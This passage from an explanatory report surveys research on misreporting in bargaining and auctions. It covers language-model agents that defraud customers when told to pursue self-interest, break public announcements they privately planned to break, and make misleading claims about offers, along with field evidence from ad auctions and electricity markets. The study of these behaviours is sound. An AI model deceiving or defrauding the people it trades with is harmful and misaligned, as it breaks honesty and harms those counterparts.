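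Bargaining theory assumes that a valuation stays private unless its owner reveals it. If a rival can extract a user's price limit from an agent's instructions, the user has another reason to give the agent a false limit. A buyer who would pay $1,000 but tells the agent $800 loses less if a rival extracts the limit, but the agent will miss any deal between $800 and $1,000.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found that telling GPT-5.1 sellers to dislike inequality or to value total welfare nearly eliminated fraud in single-round markets. The sellers diagnosed whether a customer had a small or a large problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. In the least regulated market, a seller could give too little treatment, give too much or charge for the expensive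 treatment after providing the cheap one. When given no objective or told to pursue self-interest, sellers set out to defraud customers where they could. Over repeated rounds, inequality-averse sellers rarely gave too little treatment but gave unnecessary treatment more often.

Customers who could verify the treatment could also protect themselves by comparing the seller's prices with its costs. At prices of 3 and 7, a seller earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But GPT-5.1 customers focused mainly on low prices and overlooked how the seller's profit on each treatment affected its incentives. This problem differs from bargaining over a private valuation because the seller knows more about what the customer needs, and a false diagnosis can leave the customer with a treatment that doesn't work.

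### When hard bargaining prevents trade

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models in a market that extends the split-the-difference rule to three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submits one price. Software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In one version, agents knew only their own valuation and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, they knew every valuation exactly. The table gives the share of possible gains that five of the models achieved.

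| Model | Rankings only | Exact valuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact information led sellers in every model to ask further above their costs, and buyers in all but one model to bid further below their valuations. The software still paired the right buyers and sellers almost perfectly, but many bids no longer reached the asks. For example, suppose a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a valuation of 90 each see the other's number. The seller may ask for 80 and the buyer may offer 40, because each hopes the other will settle for a small gain.

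Private information causes the losses in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, but here the losses grew when the researchers removed it. When valuations are known, many prices are possible equilibria, and two agents who submit prices only once can't coordinate on one. Revealing valuations therefore doesn't guarantee more trade, even though agents can no longer lie about them.

The effect was different when two agents could exchange offers over a single item. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents that knew only that a mutually beneficial price existed agreed 70% of the time. When they knew both agents' price limits, they agreed 93% of the time but divided the gains much less evenly. Most models divided the gains more evenly when they could make more counteroffers, but with Grok 4.7, whoever spoke first still had a large advantage.

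More information also helped when the agents had to discover which trade to make. When two agents exchanged ten kinds of goods, knowing each other's exact valuations raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains from 64% to 80%. In the bargaining task that Albayaydh and Zhao gave two small Llama models, one side valued good A more and the other valued good B more. Dividing both goods evenly would achieve 75% of the possible value, and the models' unstructured agreements averaged 75% and 76%. The agents were meant to keep their valuations private unless the rules allowed disclosure, which may have made the better trade harder to find. But a standard format for offers raised one model's result to 84%, so secrecy wasn't the only obstacle.

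Some agents in Erdogan and colleagues' conversations did make misleading claims, and rivals sometimes caught them. In a trade involving several goods, GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even agreement. In another conversation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini challenged the claim and secured the best possible trade. The paper gives these as examples, so they don't show how often a challenge succeeds.

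### Planned deception in messages

An agent that announces one action and takes another may have planned to do so, or it may have changed its mind after the announcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by recording, in every round, the action an agent privately planned, the action it announced and the action it took. They counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent had privately planned a different action from the one it announced and then followed that plan.

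Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. One was the diner's dilemma, in which everyone orders a cheap or an expensive meal and they split the bill equally. In groups of copies of one model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game but only 15.3% in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the six games and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%, so no model had a single rate of deception. Where broken announcements were most common, agents had usually stated the deviation in their private plans in more than 90% of cases. The clearest exception was a game where one player must volunteer to give up some reward for everyone's benefit, in which only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated.

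Agents that planned false announcements didn't always exploit others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents often announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left all of them better off than GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered expensive meals.

Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. The planning prompt may also have encouraged premeditation, because it had separate questions about what the agent intended to do and what it would say publicly, which could suggest that the answers might differ.

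Their two companion studies support the concern that the design affects the result. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played single-round games and broke promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without saying they were breaking a promise. But the researchers assigned the promises, so the agents could not plan a false one.

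In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues instead let GPT-5.4 agents gather resources and talk freely, using prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. Deceptive messages made up 28.65% of the total among agents with fully shared goals, compared with 21.65% among competing agents, who more often stayed silent and hoarded resources. Depending on the agents' goals, 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information. Counting false messages would therefore underestimate planned deception when agents can stay silent.

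Some broken announcements may not be deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated intentions with what they did on the next turn of a game about sustainability. The two differed 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they had permission. This measure would count an agent as dishonest if it honestly intended to keep the peace but attacked after events changed. The higher rate with permission is better evidence that some mismatches were strategic.

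As in price bargaining, agents in these games can send messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, and they may gain if a rival believes something false. But the players in the three-stage experiments know everyone's payoffs, and an announcement concerns an action that the others soon observe. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all their announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, after seeing what everyone did. A seller who overstates a minimum price may never be exposed in this way, because the buyer can complete the purchase without learning the true minimum.

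A claim about a valuation is also easier for a researcher to classify. The experimenter assigns the valuation, and it stays fixed, so a seller who names a false minimum can't have changed its mind. Most bargaining experiments don't record what the agent intended to claim before it began. Liang and Xu come closest, using a classifier to find agents that appealed to fairness in public while their private reasoning was self-interested. This mismatch suggests that the appeals were strategic, but an agent can want a larger share and still sincerely consider its offer fair.

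## Evidence from deployed bidding systems

The operator of a real auction sees only the bids, whereas an experimenter assigns the valuations. An advertiser who bids $6 for a click may value it at $6 or at $10. Researchers who study deployed systems therefore have to infer valuations using a model of how bidders behave, and any misreport they find is only as credible as that model.

The traditional model assumes that bidders are in equilibrium, so an analyst can work backwards from the bid to the valuation that would make it optimal. That assumption fits poorly with software that is still learning in a market where rivals and advertisements change daily.

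### Inferring valuations from small regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced the assumption of equilibrium with a weaker one, that each bidder has low regret, meaning it does almost as well over time as it would have with the best fixed bid. They applied it to search advertising, where a *generalised second-price auction* sells several slots on a page. Higher bids generally win higher slots, and an advertiser pays for each click the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. This auction isn't strategy-proof, because an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding below its true value to get a cheaper, lower slot.

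The method takes four steps:

1. For every alternative fixed bid, the analyst replays the recorded auctions with the rivals' bids unchanged and calculates the clicks and the cost.
2. Each higher bid gives an upper limit on the valuation. If the extra clicks had been worth more than they cost, the advertiser would regret not buying them.
3. Each lower bid gives a lower limit, because the clicks it would have lost must have been worth at least the money it would have saved.
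4. The analyst allows for some regret ε, which loosens all the limits, and keeps the valuations that satisfy every one.

A valuation *v* remains possible if *v* × Δ*P* ≤ Δ*C* + ε for every alternative bid, where Δ*P* and Δ*C* are the changes in clicks and cost from switching to that bid. For example, suppose an advertiser always bids $1.00 and could have chosen any of four other bids.

| Fixed bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day | Value of a click if regret is zero | Value of a click if regret is up to $3 a day |
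|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 | $15 | at least $0.75 | at least $0.70 |
| $0.80 | 80 | $42 | at least $0.90 | at least $0.75 |
| $1.00 (actual) | 100 | $60 | – | – |
| $1.20 | 110 | $75 | at most $1.50 | at most $1.80 |
| $1.50 | 125 | $100 | at most $1.60 | at most $1.72 |

A click must be worth between $0.90 and $1.50 if regret is zero, and between $0.75 and $1.72 if regret can be as high as $3 a day.

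If an advertiser keeps changing its bid, every possible valuation may leave it with some regret. Nekipelov and colleagues then choose the valuation that minimizes regret as a percentage of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Minimizing regret in dollars instead can give a very different valuation. If the advertiser in the table bids $0.50 half of the time and $1.50 the other half, percentage regret is lowest (26%) at a valuation of $1.67, so the average bid of $1.00 looks like 40% shading. Dollar regret is lowest ($13.25 a day) at a valuation of $0.90, so the same bids look like slight overbidding. Few advertisers triple their bids so often, and the two valuations should be closer for steadier bidders.

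Nekipelov and colleagues analysed one week of data from nine Bing accounts in the same industry. These advertisers changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that software was bidding for them. In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the inferred valuation. Almost 30% of the listings (pairs of an advertisement and a keyword) had practically no regret. In the rest, the smallest regret consistent with any valuation was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%.

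Shading can be the best response in this auction, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that the software was dishonest or mistaken. The figure is least reliable for listings with high regret, because the method assumes that regret is small. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret as a sign of ongoing learning, but the advertisers could also have been pursuing something other than profit.

The method also can't pinpoint valuations once the agents have stopped learning. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price simulation with valuations of 1 and 0.5, one agent ended up always winning. Regret is then close to zero for any valuation an analyst assumes above about 0.5 for the winner and below that for the loser. So even a perfect record of the later auctions would show only which bidder valued the item more, not by how much. Real search auctions give more information because the competition varies.

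### Testing the estimates on people

Nobody could check the Bing estimates against the advertisers' true valuations. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) therefore tested the method on 120 people whose valuations they had assigned. Groups of five competed in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes and could change their bids at any time. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the participant.

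In generalised second-price auctions, the regret method's estimates had an error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods based on equilibrium. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. In a strategy-proof version of the auction, the regret method's error was 23.4%, and averaging each person's bids was equally accurate.

The errors were largest for participants with low valuations. Those with the lowest valuation earned less than half of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the highest came within 6% of it. The low-value participants kept bidding too much, perhaps out of frustration at getting the worst slots, so the method overestimated their valuations. In the generalised second-price auctions, the estimates for this group averaged 137% of the true valuations.

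Software doesn't experience this kind of frustration, so these error rates may not apply to automated bidders. But the experiment shows that the low-regret assumption can fail more for some bidders than for others in the same market, and that the resulting errors don't average out.

### Predicting bids

A model can also be tested on how well it predicts a bidder's next bid, which the platform does observe. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) used two weeks of Bing data on 13 popular keywords and several thousand bidders. They estimated each bidder's valuation from regret, fitted a learning rate to the bidder's past bids, and used online gradient descent to predict the next one.

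The average prediction error was 12.0% for the last tenth of each bidder's record. A standard machine-learning method that used only past bids did slightly better, at 10.4%. A model that assumed bidders always played the best response to the previous hour's competition did far worse, at 27.4%.

Noti and Syrgkanis then trained the models on night-time bids and used them to predict daytime bids, on days when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The learning model's error was 16.5%, compared with 19.1% to 22.6% for the methods that used only past bids. Some of this advantage came from its information about clicks and prices. When they gave the same information to a neural network, its error fell until it was only slightly higher than the learning model's.

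Good predictions support the idea that bidders gradually adjust to what their bids earn, but they don't confirm the inferred valuations. Noti and Syrgkanis improved the predictions for 68% of bidders by assuming that bidders also aimed for a certain level of visibility. If advertisers value visibility as well as clicks, a valuation per click doesn't fully describe their preferences, and a bid that looks too high for the clicks alone may serve them well.

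*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers valuations by modelling the bidders' learning algorithm directly. The approach works with different auction formats, but the analyst has to assume the right algorithm.

### Electricity markets

In electricity markets, outsiders can estimate some generators' costs without using their bids, because the cost of running a gas plant for another hour depends mainly on its efficiency and the price of gas. In 2008 Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used such estimates to study the Texas balancing market, where generators offer extra output at short notice. Large firms asked for more than their costs, and their offers were close to the most profitable ones. Small firms asked so much for additional output that they missed profitable sales. The cost data let Hortaçsu and Puller distinguish profitable overstatement from mistakes, which is very hard to do with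 advertising bids alone.

Misreporting is harder to identify in offers from batteries. Selling stored electricity now means not selling it later, so the cost of selling depends on the operator's forecast of later prices. Suppose the operator's software forecasts a price of $90 this evening. Ignoring wear and the chance to recharge, an asking price of $90 now is honest. An analyst who forecast $60 would calculate a $30 markup. To identify a misreport, the analyst would need the software's forecast at the time of the offer.

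### Bid cycles in early search advertising

Patterns in bids can be evidence of misreporting even when valuations are unknown. Overture, an early search-advertising company, charged each advertiser the amount it bid. It also offered an autobidder that lowered a bid whenever the advertiser would still keep its position. If the top bid was $0.80 and the next was $0.60, the software cut the top bid to $0.61.

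When two advertisers used such software, their bids often rose gradually and then suddenly dropped. Suppose a third advertiser bids $0.40. The two leaders outbid each other a cent at a time until the top slot is no longer worth the extra cost to one of them. That advertiser drops to $0.41, which is enough for the second slot. The other cuts its bid to $0.42, and the climb begins again. Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents produced a similar cycle in simulated first-price auctions for two slots.

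The bids rose steadily and then fell sharply within minutes. A click's value is unlikely to change that way, so the bids almost certainly reflected strategy. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, examined Overture's auctions from June 2002 to June 2003 and estimated that Overture might have earned more revenue if it had prevented this behaviour.

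However, *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* derives an equilibrium in which advertisers acting independently can produce this kind of cycle under either first-price or second-price rules. Bidding records from two leading search engines fit the pattern. A cycle therefore doesn't show which payment rule is in use, or that bidders are colluding.

### The move to first-price display auctions

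Almost all major auctions for display advertising, which fills spaces on web pages, had switched from second-price to first-price rules by 2020, according to *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020). A bidder who had been bidding its valuation should then have started bidding below it (shading).

Suppose the two highest valuations for a space are 10 and 6. If honest bidders don't change their bids when the auction switches from second-price to first-price, the price jumps from 6 to 10 and falls only as they learn to bid below their valuations. A temporary jump in prices is therefore a sign that bidders were slow to adjust.

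Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, looked for such jumps on Xandr, a large advertising exchange. They compared publishers that switched auction formats with publishers that had not yet switched. They repeated the analysis with more weight on publishers and periods that had behaved similarly before the switch.

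| Switch | Websites | Initial price rise, basic comparison | Initial price rise, weighted comparison | Later prices in the weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Stayed higher |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Back to about the old level in ten weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Back to about the old level in fifteen weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No clear rise | Too uncertain to tell |

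Every bid request specified the auction format, so the bidding software had the information it needed. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers who used Xandr's own bidding algorithm than for other advertisers. Goke and colleagues suggest that this algorithm was better at shading bids.

A fall in average prices doesn't prove that the original bidders learned. In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) tracked bids by the same bidder to show the same advertisement in the same place on the same page, before and after another platform's switch in early 2019. Prices on the website returned to their earlier level after about five weeks, but the tracked bids fell by only about 5% on average. Three months after the switch, bidders were still shading too little for about three-quarters of the advertisements.

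To judge how much shading was enough, Alcobendas and Zeithammer assumed only that a bidder prefers its actual bid to any lower one. If a bid of *b* wins with probability *F*(*b*), and a lower bid *b*′ wins with probability *F*(*b*′), the valuation must be at least

(*b* × *F*(*b*) − *b*′ × *F*(*b*′)) / (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*b*′)).

Suppose a bidder used to bid 10 and now bids 9.50, which wins half the time. A bid of 8 would win 35% of the time. The formula gives a minimum valuation of 13. If the item is worth 10 to the bidder, the bidder earns 0.25 per auction on average but could earn 0.70 by bidding 8. On the average advertisement in the study, bidders behaved as if their valuations had risen by at least 30% at the switch.

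Alcobendas and Zeithammer chose advertisements that ran throughout the four months, and bidders may have neglected these while adjusting newer ones. Other bidders may also have adjusted more, which would explain why the average price fell. Even so, a platform that tried first-price rules for a few weeks could easily mistake a temporary increase in revenue, caused by bidders' slow adjustment, for a lasting one.

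The calculation also assumes that bidders had been bidding their full valuations under second-price rules. In the example, a bidder with a valuation of 13 who had bid only 10 before the switch would produce the same data, and its later bid of 9.50 could be sensible. Many bidders did not trust the auctions before the switch, which gave them a reason to underbid.

### When bidders doubt the auctioneer

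Publishers often saw a large gap between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70%, and wanted to capture more of it. Sellers introduced minimum prices that software adjusted in real time. Goke and colleagues recount that advertisers complained these minimums were suspiciously close to the highest bid, and some suspected that sellers set them after seeing the bids. If so, the winner of a supposed second-price auction paid nearly its own bid.

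Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li formalised this problem in 2020. They call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. They prove that no revenue-maximising auction with a single round of sealed bids is both credible and strategy-proof. The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and so what it should pay. An ascending auction can be both credible and strategy-proof.

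Suppose a bidder with a valuation of *v* thinks there is a probability *p* that the auctioneer will invent a bid just below the winner's. If the highest real rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, a bid of *b* up to 20 earns on average

(*b*/20) × (*v* − (1 + *p*) × *b*/2).

The best bid is *v*/(1 + *p*), where *v* is the bidder's valuation and *p* is the probability it assigns to the auctioneer cheating. For a valuation of 10, the best bid is 10 if the bidder expects no cheating, 8 if it expects cheating a quarter of the time, and 5 if it expects cheating every time. A bid of 8 is then correct given what the bidder believes, but a budget-limited autobidder could place the same bid in an honest auction.

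Google's advertising auctions show that a platform can change prices or access without bidders seeing how. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had monopoly power in search text advertising and had adjusted its auctions to raise prices. Google made the increases gradually so advertisers would take them for normal fluctuations. In one adjustment, known as squashing, it gave the runner-up's advertisement a better score, which raised the price the winner paid.

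In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising exchange. One of the practices at issue was that Google's publisher software gave the exchange advance notice of the best rival bid. Google disputed both decisions, which concerned market power and favouritism and did not depend on a finding that Google had invented bids.

Even in a first-price auction, a bidder that sees a rival's bid in advance can harm the rival without changing what the rival bids. Suppose two bidders have valuations uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. In the ordinary equilibrium, a bidder with a valuation of 10 bids 5 and wins half the time. If the other bidder sees that bid first, it will bid higher whenever its own valuation is above 5. The best bid is still 5, but it now wins only a quarter of the time. To detect this, an investigator would have to look at who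 won, or at the platform's internal records.

### Language-model agents trading real goods

There is much less field evidence on language models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated for them in a Slack channel without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

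Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals it did not carry out. In two of them, it randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

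Anthropic did not report how honestly the agents represented their users' valuations. It could have compared the prices users gave in their interviews with what the agents wrote on Slack. But if a user had overstated their minimum price in the interview, an agent that repeated it would have looked honest.

Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item. Almost all of the difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. The prices that users gave their agents therefore seem to have mattered more than the bargaining style they requested. The experiment can't show whether those sellers exaggerated or had better things to sell.

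The published messages also show how hard it would be to score honesty. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it had up to $100 for a bicycle, then pleaded poverty and bought one for $65. It had revealed a spending limit that a skilled negotiator would have hidden, and its claim of hardship was part of the role its user had requested. Another agent invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a dog, but the outing was free, so there was no price to influence. A count of false statements would include both claims but reveal little about strategic misreporting.

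The traders were also colleagues who would see each other afterwards, and Anthropic did not design the market to be especially competitive. Strangers, or companies with more money at stake, might give their agents different instructions.

### What a record of bids can prove

Field data can settle some questions without knowledge of bidders' valuations. The format changes show that automated bidders don't always adjust immediately to new rules, and the Bing data are evidence against the assumption that they always play a best response to the latest competition. But bids alone can't establish that a particular bid was a misreport, or why an agent made it. Even an accurate inference from an agent's behaviour would recover only the valuation the agent was using, and Kolumbus and Nisan showed that a user may have good reason to enter a false one.

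An investigator who found a bid of 8 in a second-price auction for an item worth 10 would need different evidence for each possible explanation.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The software is making a budget last | The advertiser's budget and the software's record of spending |
| The bidder expects the auctioneer to raise the price | Bids for similar items under rules the bidder can verify |
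| A learning agent no longer gets useful feedback | Whether it bids more after a period of varied competition |
| The user told the agent that the item was worth 8 | The valuation entered and an independent estimate of the user's profit |

Most of this information belongs to platforms, advertisers and software vendors. Rawat notes that data from real algorithmic auctions are scarce because most auctions are proprietary. A platform could obtain some of the missing evidence by randomly varying its minimum prices or the feedback it gives to bidders. It would need to run such tests for months, since bidders in the 2019 switch had still not fully adjusted three months later.
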